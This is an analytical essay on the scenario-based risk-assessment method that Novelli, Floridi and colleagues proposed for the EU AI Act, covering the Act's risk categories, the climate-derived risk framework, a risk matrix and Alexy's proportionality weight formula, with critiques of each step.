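# The proposal by Novelli, Floridi and colleagues for scenario-based risk assessment under the EU AI Act

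## The AI Act's risk categories and the objection to fixing them in advance

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its principle is that legal duties should rise with risk, so it bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on some others and leaves most alone. While the Act was still a draft, five scholars argued that it assessed risk badly because it sorted AI systems mainly by field of use. They proposed using a framework from climate-change research to assess each system in a concrete scenario (one system, in one setting, with whatever raises or lowers its risk there). The result would determine the system's legal category.

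The five are Claudio Novelli, Federico Casolari, Antonino Rotolo, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. At the time, Taddeo worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and the other four worked in legal studies at the University of Bologna, with Floridi also at Yale. They first sketched the proposal in a five-page article in *AI & Society* in July 2023. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), published in *Digital Society* in March 2024, gave the full method, including a worked-out test for weighing competing values. Both articles address drafts of the Act. The first refers to the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, and the second takes its list of categories from the compromise amendments of May 2023. The final Act, dated 13 June 2024, changed some of what they had criticised and dropped some of what they had praised.

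### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official definition of risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. The legislators estimated this risk for whole groups of uses and wrote the results into lists, so nobody calculates it for a particular system in order to classify it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview presents the results as four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

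The unacceptable-risk category covers the practices that Article 5 bans. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, added by legislators in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. A system can fall into this category in two ways under Article 6 (European Commission, *Article 6*). The first applies to products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, and to safety components of those products, if an outside body must check the product before sale. Software for robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second applies to particular uses, such as scoring exams or sorting CVs, that Annex III lists under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services,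 law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice together with democratic processes. The provider, who develops a high-risk system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, must manage its risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The deployer, who uses the system in its own work, has lighter duties.

"Limited risk" is the usual name for systems subject to transparency duties under Article 50. Providers must, for instance, make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. These duties also apply to some high-risk systems, so the levels overlap. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, counts as minimal risk, and the Act leaves it largely to voluntary codes. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules.

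Only some of the AI Act's risk-based rules apply today. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The new dates are in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
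| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; for marking synthetic content, 2 December 2026 if the system was already on the market | 2 August 2026 for all |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | no such ban |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

The Council of the EU (2026), in the text it agreed with the Parliament, blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities. The delay covers the classification rules, but not the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on them. No provider has yet had to classify a system under those rules, so claims about how well the categories work are still based on reading the law.

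### The argument in four premises

Novelli and his co-authors do not number their steps, but their argument comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

Premise 1: The Act assigns AI systems to risk categories mainly by their technology and their broad field of use.

The second premise is that the same system can do more or less harm depending on where someone uses it, on whom, and with what safeguards.

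One premise of the objection is that the legislators, by fixing the risk category in advance, also fixed the balance between the values at stake and left nobody the means to revisit it in a particular case.

The fourth premise is that a balance set in advance will often be wrong, making the rules too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

Novelli, Floridi and colleagues conclude that risk categories should be assigned to scenarios, so the same system could count as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk depending on conditions.

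The claim that risk depends on setting is the easiest of these to accept. A hospital might use a program that ranks job applicants to order applications that two recruiters will read in full anyway. A staffing agency might use the same program to reject recent migrants automatically, with nobody checking and no practical way to complain. Harm is much more likely at the agency, and the applicants there are much less able to cope with it. Yet the Act puts the program in the same category in both places, because ranking applicants is a listed use.

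Novelli and colleagues adopt a criticism that Nathalie Smuha and others made of the Commission's first proposal: the law treats legal values as if they were technical standards, which a product either meets or fails. A measure that protects one value, such as privacy, equality or access to a public service, can set back another, and the extent varies from case to case. They therefore want someone to weigh these effects in each scenario, whereas the Act, as they read it, relies on a balance that legislators set in advance for all cases.

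Novelli, Floridi and colleagues focus mostly on compliance costs when they describe the consequences of fixing risk categories in advance. If nobody can reduce these costs where they are disproportionate, providers may stay out of the European market and the public may lose the benefits of their systems. Novelli and colleagues say much less about rules that are too lenient, although their premises lead just as directly to that problem, since a system outside the Act's lists escapes the high-risk duties however dangerous its setting.

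The weak step in the argument is the one from Premise 3 to Premise 4. Every general rule fixes a balance in advance. A speed limit is wrong for some drivers on some nights, but few people conclude that each driver should have a personal limit. To show that the Act's lists are worse than judging case by case, one would need to know how often and how badly they misclassify systems, and compare that with the errors and expense of individual assessment. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues argue from the structure of the law and give no such figures. The figures cannot come from enforcement either, because the high-risk duties have been postponed.

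A later amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), offers some support for the 2024 complaint by Novelli, Floridi and colleagues that the Act's fixed categories can be too strict. In its recitals, the legislators conceded that the original definition of "safety component" risked stretching the high-risk category further than a risk-based approach would justify. However, they kept the list of high-risk systems and redrafted the definition instead of adopting scenario-based assessment. Under the new definition, a system that serves only convenience or efficiency, for example, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

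### How far the final text answers the complaint

The claim that categories follow the field of use was always a little too broad, and it fits the adopted Act less well than it fitted the drafts. Annex III lists uses within fields, so a timetabling program does not become high-risk merely because a school runs it. Classification also depends on the system's "intended purpose", and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the statutory definition, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. Context therefore counts, but it is the context the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents before anyone uses the system.

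The most direct concession is Article 6(3). Under it, a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Read alone, that sentence would give Novelli and his colleagues much of what they wanted. The next one narrows it sharply, because the exemption applies only where the system meets at least one of four conditions:

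- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a human has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk regardless of other circumstances. Profiling, a term from EU data-protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. The applicant-ranking program almost certainly does this, so it stays high-risk however careful the hospital's recruiters are.

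All four conditions concern how large a part the system plays in a decision, not whom the decision affects, how badly off those people are, or what protections they already have. A provider gets no exemption merely for having excellent safeguards and a low rate of harm. According to LexBlog, the Commission's draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of the conditions, under which a provider cannot escape the category just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

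Earlier drafts of the Act were closer to what Novelli and his colleagues proposed. The Parliament's 2023 text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. Novelli and his colleagues welcomed this test but criticised it for lacking a method, and offered their own. The adopted Act does not define significant risk. It uses the four conditions instead, which are far easier to check but much less like a risk assessment.

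The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and show the documents to an authority that requests them. Under the 2026 amendment, providers no longer have to enter a short summary of their grounds in the register, so outsiders can see a little less of that reasoning.

Article 7 addresses another complaint from Novelli and his co-authors, that the categories could not adapt. It lets the Commission change Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or Council can block. The text of *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eleven criteria for judging whether a use is risky enough to add. They include the system's autonomy, the number of people it could harm, whether those people are in a weak position relative to the deployer, what protection existing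 EU law offers, and how large and how likely the benefits are. These criteria closely resemble the co-authors' own scheme of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, with a weighing of benefits added. The Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. In 2024 Novelli and his co-authors objected that the law had no way to relax its limits as technology improved, but that objection no longer holds for Annex III. Their other objection still holds, because the Commission can add new uses only within the eight existing areas.

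The final Act contains something like a scenario assessment, but the Commission carries it out for a whole class of uses. Neither the provider of a single system nor the people that system affects can ask for one.

The new 2026 ban is an odd exception, and it goes further towards the position of Novelli, Floridi and colleagues than anything in Article 6. Where a provider did not intend its image generator to produce intimate pictures without consent, the ban applies only if both such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. One generator can therefore be banned while another with the same abilities is lawful because it has adequate safeguards.

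### Too little risk analysis, or too much

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, reached a similar conclusion in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports regulation by risk but argues that important parts of the Act are not based on it, because the categories are closed and nobody weighs a system's benefits against its dangers. Industry funded the study, which is relevant to Ebers's complaint that the rules are too heavy but does not make the complaint false. He somewhat overstates the point about benefits, since the Commission must consider them when it revises Annex III. An individual provider, however, cannot rely on benefits under Article 6(3) or any other classification rule.

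Fanny Hidvegi and Daniel Leufer, then at the digital-rights organisation Access Now, criticised the risk-based approach from the opposite side. In early 2021, before the Commission published its proposal, they and Estelle Massé argued that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks. On this view, a company must respect a right whether the chance of violating it is high or low. Making protection depend on a risk score treats the right as negotiable and leaves much of the negotiating to the company that wants to sell the system.

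This criticism applies more strongly to the scenario method than to the Act. The Act's ban on social scoring at least holds regardless of anyone's estimate, whereas Novelli and his colleagues would let even the unacceptable category depend on conditions. They would answer that rights conflict, that someone has to resolve the conflict, and that it is better to do so openly with a proportionality test than implicitly in a list. That is a fair answer where two rights conflict, but it is less convincing where a right is weighed against a provider's compliance costs, and Novelli and his colleagues include both kinds of interest in the test.

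A simpler argument for fixed lists is that people can use them. A provider can look up its category before it spends money on development, an authority can check the answer from the documents, and a company in Portugal should get the same result as one in Finland. Novelli, Floridi and colleagues concede part of this in their 2023 sketch, where they say that broad categories make systems easier to approve and monitor, and that scenario assessment might deter investment at first. They expect the benefits of better-fitting rules to outweigh these drawbacks in the long run, which is possible, but they do not estimate either the benefits or the drawbacks.

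The lists are not simple either. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines explaining how Article 6 works. The draft came out on 19 May, is not binding, and runs to 451 numbered paragraphs. If deciding which systems belong on a list takes that much guidance, a method that requires a fresh judgement of the people, dangers and safeguards in every setting will need much more guidance, or more trust in whoever makes the judgements.

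## Building a risk scenario from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Novelli, Floridi and colleagues proposed a method with two steps. An assessor first uses the climate framework to estimate the risk in a scenario and reads a provisional legal category from a table. The assessor then tests whether that category is proportionate.

### The climate framework

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, traces the risks of a changing climate to three determinants: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a heatwave, the heat is the hazard, the people it reaches are exposed, and old age or a badly ventilated home makes some of them more vulnerable. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences. Under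 its guidance, IPCC authors should describe the uncertainty but need not quantify it.

Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, argued that many assessments misjudge risk because they ignore how its causes interact. To hazard, exposure and vulnerability they added a fourth determinant, response, which covers what people do about a risk, including doing nothing. A response can make matters worse. Growing crops for fuel, for example, cuts emissions but can displace food crops. Simpson and colleagues also divided each determinant into individual factors, called drivers, and sorted assessments into three levels of complexity.

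The European heatwave of 2018 illustrates the first two levels. At the first level, an assessment takes one driver for each determinant. For rail transport, the hazard was extreme heat, the vulnerability was the track's limited tolerance of heat, and the exposure was the time the track spent in it. The response was to restrict shipping, the alternative to rail, because rivers were low. At the second level, an assessment considers several drivers together, such as the wind, drought and heat behind the wildfires that killed more than 100 people in Attica, Greece. At the third level, separate risks affect one another. During Cape Town's drought of 2015–2018, richer households paid for private water supplies, so the city faced a loss of revenue from them as well as a loss of tourism.

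The IPCC adapted this scheme for its Sixth Assessment Report but kept only hazard, exposure and vulnerability as determinants, which it described as "shaped by responses". Novelli and colleagues use the version that includes response as a fourth determinant. They place the AI Act at the simplest level because it considers some determinants of risk but not how the drivers within them interact.

### How far AI risk resembles climate risk

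Novelli and colleagues give two reasons for borrowing the IPCC's climate risk framework. Climate and AI risks both depend on many interacting factors, so outcomes vary with context, and the framework is detailed and widely recognised. These are good reasons to use it as a checklist, but they do not show that it will measure AI risk accurately, since epidemics and bank failures also have many interacting causes.

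The two fields differ most over exposure. Climate exposure is largely physical, and a surveyor can count the houses on a flood plain, although Reisinger and colleagues also include cultural and even spiritual values among the things at risk. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right to a fair trial, which nobody can survey like houses. Exposure is hard to separate from harm when the thing at risk is a right. A surveyor can place a house on the flood plain without knowing whether a flood would damage it, but saying that software exposes the right of defence already implies that the software might violate it.

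Hazard and vulnerability are also harder to separate. A town's poverty does not make a storm stronger, but a model trained on biased records can be dangerous because the people it assesses have already suffered discrimination. Novelli and colleagues want assessors to take this link into account, but assessors who do so can easily count the same disadvantage twice.

### Determinants, drivers and interactions

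The applicant-ranking program from the earlier example, which a staffing agency uses to reject recent migrants automatically, has drivers under all four determinants.

- **Hazard** is a potential source of harm. It may be technical, such as an opaque model or biased data, or lie in how people build and supervise the system. At the agency, it could be training data from employers who rarely hired migrants.
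- **Exposure** covers the people, goods, rights and values that the hazard could affect. Here it includes the applicants, their chance of a job and their right to equal treatment.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes those exposed more likely to suffer harm, such as poverty, poor health or little education. Novelli and colleagues also count the lack of supervisory bodies and procedures. The migrants may have no practical way to complain.
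- **Response** means the measures already in place that reduce the risk, including other laws, such as the EU's data-protection rules. A recruiter who reads every application would be a response, but the agency has none.

The first three terms had already been applied to AI. In January 2023, six months before the first sketch of the proposal, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*. They sorted the frameworks' contents by hazard, exposure, vulnerability and "mitigation risk", meaning risk that safeguards create or do not remove. None of the frameworks named these factors, but all 16 covered vulnerability and 15 covered hazard and exposure. Only two touched on mitigation risk.

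Xia and colleagues took the terms from conventional risk management and used them differently. For them, a vulnerability is a weakness inside the AI system and a hazard comes from outside it. Biased training data would therefore be a vulnerability in their review but a hazard in Novelli and colleagues' method. Novelli and colleagues add attention to responses and interactions, and try to derive a legal category from them.

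Drivers can interact in three ways. The interaction is aggregate when independent drivers each add to the risk, as when a system has coding mistakes and is also poorly supervised. It is compounding when drivers combine to produce a particular effect. For example, unrepresentative data and a model that fits its training data too closely can together cause errors that neither would cause alone, and poverty and ethnicity can together make a person more vulnerable. The interaction is cascading when one driver sets off others, as when a model's opacity makes it hard to predict, and then hard to control or secure.

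The same three patterns can link AI risk to extrinsic risks, which arise from markets, infrastructure, liability rules and other factors outside the system. Novelli and colleagues give the example of a biased system that misdiagnoses skin cancer in a country with outdated liability law. They introduce this as an aggregate interaction but then describe the result as compounded. The inconsistency matters because an assessor could add up independent drivers but would need another rule for drivers that change each other's effects. Extrinsic risks are also hard to fit into the climate framework. Novelli and colleagues assume that each has its own determinants, although Reisinger and colleagues warn that hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not generally fit the liability and financial risks that arise from responses to climate change.

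Ancillary risks are those created by regulation itself. A ban forfeits any good a system would have done, may discourage innovation, and may leave people with a more dangerous substitute. Novelli and colleagues want the overall risk magnitude to take account of these risks, but they do not explain whether they should raise or lower it. If an assessor adds them to the other risks, a system whose ban would do great harm is rated as riskier, and so moves closer to a ban. The harms of regulating a system should instead count against regulating it, so they belong in the proportionality test.

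### Software that predicts reoffending

The main example in the 2024 article is software that helps a criminal court to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

The hazard drivers are opacity, unreliability, old or incomplete data, and poor validity (the software does not measure what it should). Together they can lead the software to overestimate reoffending in certain demographic groups without anyone noticing. If the court could see how the software reached its score, someone would be more likely to find the fault in the data and correct it. Novelli and colleagues therefore treat the transparent and opaque versions as two scenarios with different risks.

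Defendants are directly exposed, along with equality, the right of defence and the principle that punishment should follow personal guilt. The assessor must also consider the values that the software serves, such as public safety and efficient trials. This is a broad use of "exposure", since Reisinger and colleagues reserve "risk" for adverse consequences and use other words for benefits. Design choices can also bring values into conflict. Software that leaves out personal history to avoid bias will also leave out a defendant's efforts at rehabilitation.

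Ethnicity, poverty and lack of education make some defendants more vulnerable. A lack of data literacy among judges and lawyers also makes defendants more vulnerable, because judges and lawyers may trust a score they do not understand. Responses include data-quality standards, bias checks, human oversight, and rules against using indicators such as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic or social background. Liability is one of the extrinsic risks, since an unjustly prolonged detention could lead to lawsuits, and the prospect of lawsuits could deter investment.

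A Dutch case shows that these drivers are realistic. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection think tank, reports in its series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it got the risk of reoffending wrong in a quarter of cases, used outdated data, broke privacy law and could discriminate. The justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. The framework would have prompted an assessor to ask about old data and bias, but finding the error rate required an investigation of the tool in use.

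Novelli and colleagues used a draft of the Act that put software that predicts reoffending in the unacceptable category. The adopted Act is less strict. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, it bans predictions that a person will commit a crime only if they rest solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The European Commission lists software that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending as high-risk, with no exemption under Article 6(3) because the software profiles people. Under the scenario method, better safeguards could take such software out of the high-risk category.

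### From likelihood and severity to a category

The assessor needs the likelihood and severity of harm to assign a risk category. Novelli and colleagues derive likelihood from hazard (how dangerous the software is) and response (how well existing measures prevent harm). They derive severity from hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

This division does not fit their own example well. A fast appeal is a response, but it mainly makes a wrongful detention shorter and so less severe. Judges who over-trust a score are a vulnerability, but they make a wrong decision more likely. Supervision counts as a response when it is present and a vulnerability when it is absent, so it would affect likelihood in one scenario and severity in another.

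The assessor then looks up the two values in a matrix:

| Severity of harm | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
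| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that others might fill in the cells differently, and suggest that a moderate harm with a likelihood of 20–40% could count as high risk. The top-left corner is a bigger problem, because a major harm with a likelihood of 19% counts as limited risk there, while a light harm with a likelihood of 65% counts as high risk elsewhere in the table. The provider of a system with a 19% chance of causing the worst kind of harm would therefore have only transparency duties.

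Changing that one cell to "high" would not be enough. The first column covers probabilities from zero to 20%, so the cell would also include major harms with a one-in-a-million chance, and very many systems could conceivably cause one. The matrix needs several columns for small probabilities, where most of the difficult cases are likely to fall.

### Which event the probability describes

A second hard case arises however the cells are filled in. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm each time someone uses it. For a single use, the risk is minimal under the matrix. Over 1,000 independent uses, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, and the risk becomes unacceptable. Without any change to the system, its category becomes high-risk after 224 uses and unacceptable after 916.

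Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a probability always refers to an event, and that the Act does not specify which one. The event might be that a particular interaction causes harm, or that some interaction causes harm within a year, and the second is usually far more likely. Novelli and colleagues do not specify the event either, and both choices cause problems in their matrix. Measuring probability per use would leave a mass-market product unrestricted however many people it hurts. Measuring it across all uses would ban almost any popular product that occasionally causes serious harm, but would leave an equally faulty product unrestricted if it sold badly.

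The assumption that errors are independent is also questionable. A biased model tends to repeat its mistake on the same kind of person, so its errors cluster. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one error but means more victims when errors occur. The matrix doesn't account for the number of victims unless the assessor includes it in severity.

Gasiola and colleagues worry that providers will choose whichever interpretation suits them, which they call "risk hacking". A provider could also gain by collecting little data. If it tests a system 100 times and sees no harm, one standard method gives a probability of zero. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the same result is compatible with harm in about 3% of uses, and at that rate the chance of at least one harm in the next 100 uses is 95%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would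 make a bad result harder to hide, though someone would still have to decide which estimate determines the category.

### Assessing severity first

Gasiola and colleagues also question whether probability and severity should count equally. If an assessor multiplies them, an extreme but improbable harm can be rated a small risk. The matrix of Novelli and colleagues has the same problem in its first column, although it does not multiply the two. Gasiola and colleagues prefer a severity-first approach, in which the assessor sets a threshold for severity and considers probability only for systems above it.

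Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act already puts severity before probability. Its ban on real-time facial recognition and other remote biometric identification by police in public places has exceptions, but does not depend on how likely harm is in a given case. Annex III likewise lists uses with severe effects, and a low probability of harm matters only afterwards, under Article 6(3). This is an interpretation, since the Act's definition of risk does not rank severity above probability, but it fits the structure of the bans and lists better than the matrix does. Gasiola and colleagues accept that a very low probability can still lower the category, for instance from a ban to the high-risk duties. On that view, a major harm with a 19% likelihood would hardly drop to limited risk.

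Severity is also hard to assess. Gasiola and colleagues point out that harm to a right such as privacy may leave no visible trace, that people experience it differently, and that it has no natural unit. An EU court once awarded €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data, but nobody can price damage to democracy in that way. They conclude that assessors can still rank harms. The five severity levels in the matrix are such a ranking, but Novelli and colleagues name them without defining them. If an extra month of wrongful detention has a 50% likelihood, the software is high-risk if assessors call that harm "serious" but unacceptable if they call it "major".

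### The missing conversion rule

The largest gap is in the step before the matrix, where Novelli and colleagues give no rule for turning drivers into a likelihood or a severity. They explain that the hazard determinant becomes "heavier" when its drivers are stronger or more likely to combine, but not how much heavier, or how much human oversight would offset it. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every driver in the reoffending example and still choose different cells in the matrix.

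They could also disagree about which harm to enter. The software might often cause a moderate harm, such as needlessly strict release conditions, and occasionally a major one, such as years of wrongful detention. The software is high-risk if the assessor enters the moderate harm at a likelihood of 50%, but limited-risk if the assessor enters the major harm at 10%. The method has no rule for whether to take the worse result, add the harms together or do something else.

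A climate assessment can tolerate some of this vagueness because it informs decisions that others will make. Under the proposal, the result would determine whether a company may sell its product. It would be useful to give several assessors the same scenario and compare the categories they choose, but the 2024 article reports no such trial. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for assessing AI risk often lack thorough testing in different organisations and remain theoretical or specific to one domain.

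Even the reoffending example does not show how the conversion is done. Novelli and colleagues list the drivers but do not estimate a likelihood or severity for the software. They assume that its risk matches its category in the draft Act, unacceptable, and go on to the proportionality test.

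## Weighing values with the proportionality test

The category from the matrix is provisional, because its restrictions also sacrifice benefits. Banning the reoffending software, for example, would remove whatever it adds to public safety or the speed of trials. Novelli and colleagues therefore want the assessor to check that the restrictions are not "grossly disproportionate" to the protection they provide.

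### A standard from British safety law

The phrase comes from a principle in British safety law that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the 1949 judgment that defined the standard, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal told owners to weigh each risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. They could omit a precaution only if they showed that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. ALARP therefore favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, because owners must take a precaution even when it costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

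ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") divides risks into three bands. An intolerable risk is allowed only in extraordinary circumstances, a tolerable risk requires every reasonably practicable precaution, and a broadly accepted risk requires only good practice. Novelli and colleagues place banned AI systems in the intolerable band, high-risk and limited-risk systems in the tolerable band, and minimal-risk systems in the broadly accepted band. The match is loose for limited-risk systems, because a duty to be transparent falls short of requiring every reasonably practicable precaution.

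EU law has never fully adopted ALARP. The Commission took the United Kingdom to the EU's Court of Justice over a version of the principle in British workplace law because it thought this version was inconsistent with an EU directive. The Court dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not clearly identified the standard it accused Britain of failing to meet. The Court did not decide whether the principle was compatible with the directive.

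Novelli and colleagues keep ALARP's tolerance for extra cost but give cost-benefit analysis only a supporting role. They think it treats fundamental rights poorly because it expresses everything in one unit, usually market prices. They take their method for weighing values from constitutional law.

### Alexy's proportionality test

Courts use a proportionality test when a measure that serves one right or public goal restricts another. Novelli and colleagues adopt the German legal theorist Robert Alexy's version, which has three parts.

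- **Suitability:** the measure must actually advance the goal. A ban on reoffending software that did nothing for defendants would fail.
- **Necessity:** if two measures serve the goal about equally well, the state must choose the one that intrudes less on the competing value.
- **Proportionality in the narrow sense:** the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

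In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) illustrates narrow proportionality with two decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. He grades both the interference with a right and the reason for it as light, moderate or serious. A duty to print health warnings on tobacco interfered only lightly with the producers' freedom to do business, and the dangers of smoking were a serious reason for it, so the duty was plainly justified.

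The other decision concerned *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that a lower court had ordered to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer. The Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It accepted damages for calling the officer a "cripple", which was a serious attack on his personality rights, but rejected them for calling him a "born Murderer", because the magazine had made similar jokes about other people's names and the injury was moderate at most.

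### The weight formula

Alexy also expressed this comparison as a ratio, which Novelli and colleagues simplify to:

W = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

In the reoffending example, the software serves public safety (x) and endangers the principle that punishment should follow personal guilt (y).

- **Ix** is how severely the category's restrictions interfere with x.
- **Cy** is how important it is to protect y in this scenario, given the hazards, vulnerabilities and responses there.
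- **Wx and Wy** are abstract weights, meaning how much each value counts apart from any particular case. Alexy gives the right to life more abstract weight than the general freedom to act, but thinks many constitutional principles weigh the same. Equal weights cancel out.
- **W** is the resulting weight of x against y. The higher it is, the harder the restrictions are to justify.

Each factor takes the value 1, 2, 4 or 16. Ix is 1 for the minimal-risk category, 2 for limited, 4 for high and 16 for unacceptable. Cy is 1 if protecting y is of light importance, 2 if moderate, 4 if severe and 16 if major. The abstract weights use the same numbers. Novelli and colleagues accept a category if W lies between 1 and 4. Outside that range, the category's measures are too soft or too strict, and the assessor should consider another category.

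Fixing Ix by category is convenient but crude, because a ban scores 16 even when the software barely improves public safety and banning it would therefore reduce safety very little. The simplified formula also leaves out the reliability of the premises, which Alexy's full version includes. A guess about how often software is wrong about defendants therefore counts as much as a careful measurement.

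Novelli and colleagues call the range from 1 to 4 reasonable but don't derive it. One plausible interpretation is that it follows ALARP, so that the cost of a restriction may exceed its benefit, but not grossly, and 4 would mark the point where the excess becomes gross. The number resembles the rules of thumb that HSE reports in its principles for cost-benefit analysis, which allow costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. However, HSE lets the permitted ratio rise with the risk and has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, so a fixed limit of 4 is more rigid than the standard it seems to copy.

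It also departs from Alexy, for whom a result above 1 means that the restricted principle prevails and the restriction is unjustified. The German cases come out the opposite way on the scale of Novelli and colleagues. The award for "born Murderer" scores 4/2 = 2, so it would pass, although the Constitutional Court rejected it. The tobacco warnings score 1/4, so they would fail as too soft, although Alexy treats them as an obvious case of a justified restriction. A constitutional court asks whether the state has gone too far, whereas the range from 1 to 4 allows stronger restrictions and also sets a minimum.

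### Why a ban and regulation can both pass

In the reoffending example, Novelli and colleagues give both principles an abstract weight of 4, set Cy at 4 and enter 16 for the interference. The result, (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, is at the top of the range, and they conclude that the category is appropriate. With Cy at 2, the result would be 8 and the category would need revision.

The calculation contains several slips. The article attributes the 16 to the high-risk category, although its scale gives 16 to a ban and 4 to high-risk treatment. It names legal certainty as the value that suffers, although it has just introduced safety, and calls 2 a "light" value when the scale makes it moderate. Two earlier illustrations use the value 8, which is not on the scale.

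A reader can repair most of these, but the confusion between banning and regulating hides a real problem. High-risk treatment gives (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1, which also passes. When the abstract weights are equal, W is simply Ix divided by Cy, so it is easy to check every combination:

| Importance of protecting y | Ban | High-risk duties | Limited-risk duties | Minimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major (16) | 1, passes | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
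| Severe (4) | 4, passes | 1, passes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Moderate (2) | 8 | 2, passes | 1, passes | 1/2 |
| Light (1) | 16 | 4, passes | 2, passes | 1, passes |

The formula gives a single category only when protecting y is of major importance. When it is of light importance, the same system could face the full high-risk duties or none. An upper limit of 1, as in Alexy's use, would leave exactly one category in each row. But the formula would then merely relabel "severe" as "high-risk" and "moderate" as "limited", and the result would depend entirely on the judgment of how important it is to protect y.

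The proportionality test can leave several acceptable answers, which is not a problem for a court. *Una vez más*, an article on Alexy's formula in the journal *Discusiones*, treats the laws of balancing as limits on discretion, not as rules of preference. On that view, a legislature may choose any option within the limits, and judges step in only when it exceeds them. But someone who has to put an AI system into one legal category needs more guidance than these limits provide.

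High-risk duties keep the software in use, so they reduce public safety less than a ban does. Under the necessity test, they make the ban unnecessary only if they also protect defendants about equally well. A ban stops every wrong score, while data checks and human oversight stop only some. The ban therefore passes the test, and the test does not settle the choice between them, unless judges make worse mistakes without the software. That is possible but would need evidence.

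Taken literally, ALARP favours the ban. It requires further precautions until their burden becomes grossly disproportionate, so the assessor must choose the strictest category that passes. Proportionality in constitutional law restrains the state, so it would favour the milder category. Combining the two traditions leaves the assessor with no rule for choosing between the two categories.

In their general description of the method, Novelli and colleagues suggest that the assessor compare risk categories and prefer the one that best serves all the values together. This rule would be sensible, but it requires a total across every value at stake, and the formula compares only two. Their worked example does not apply the rule, because it tests only one category.

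### Whether rights can share a scale

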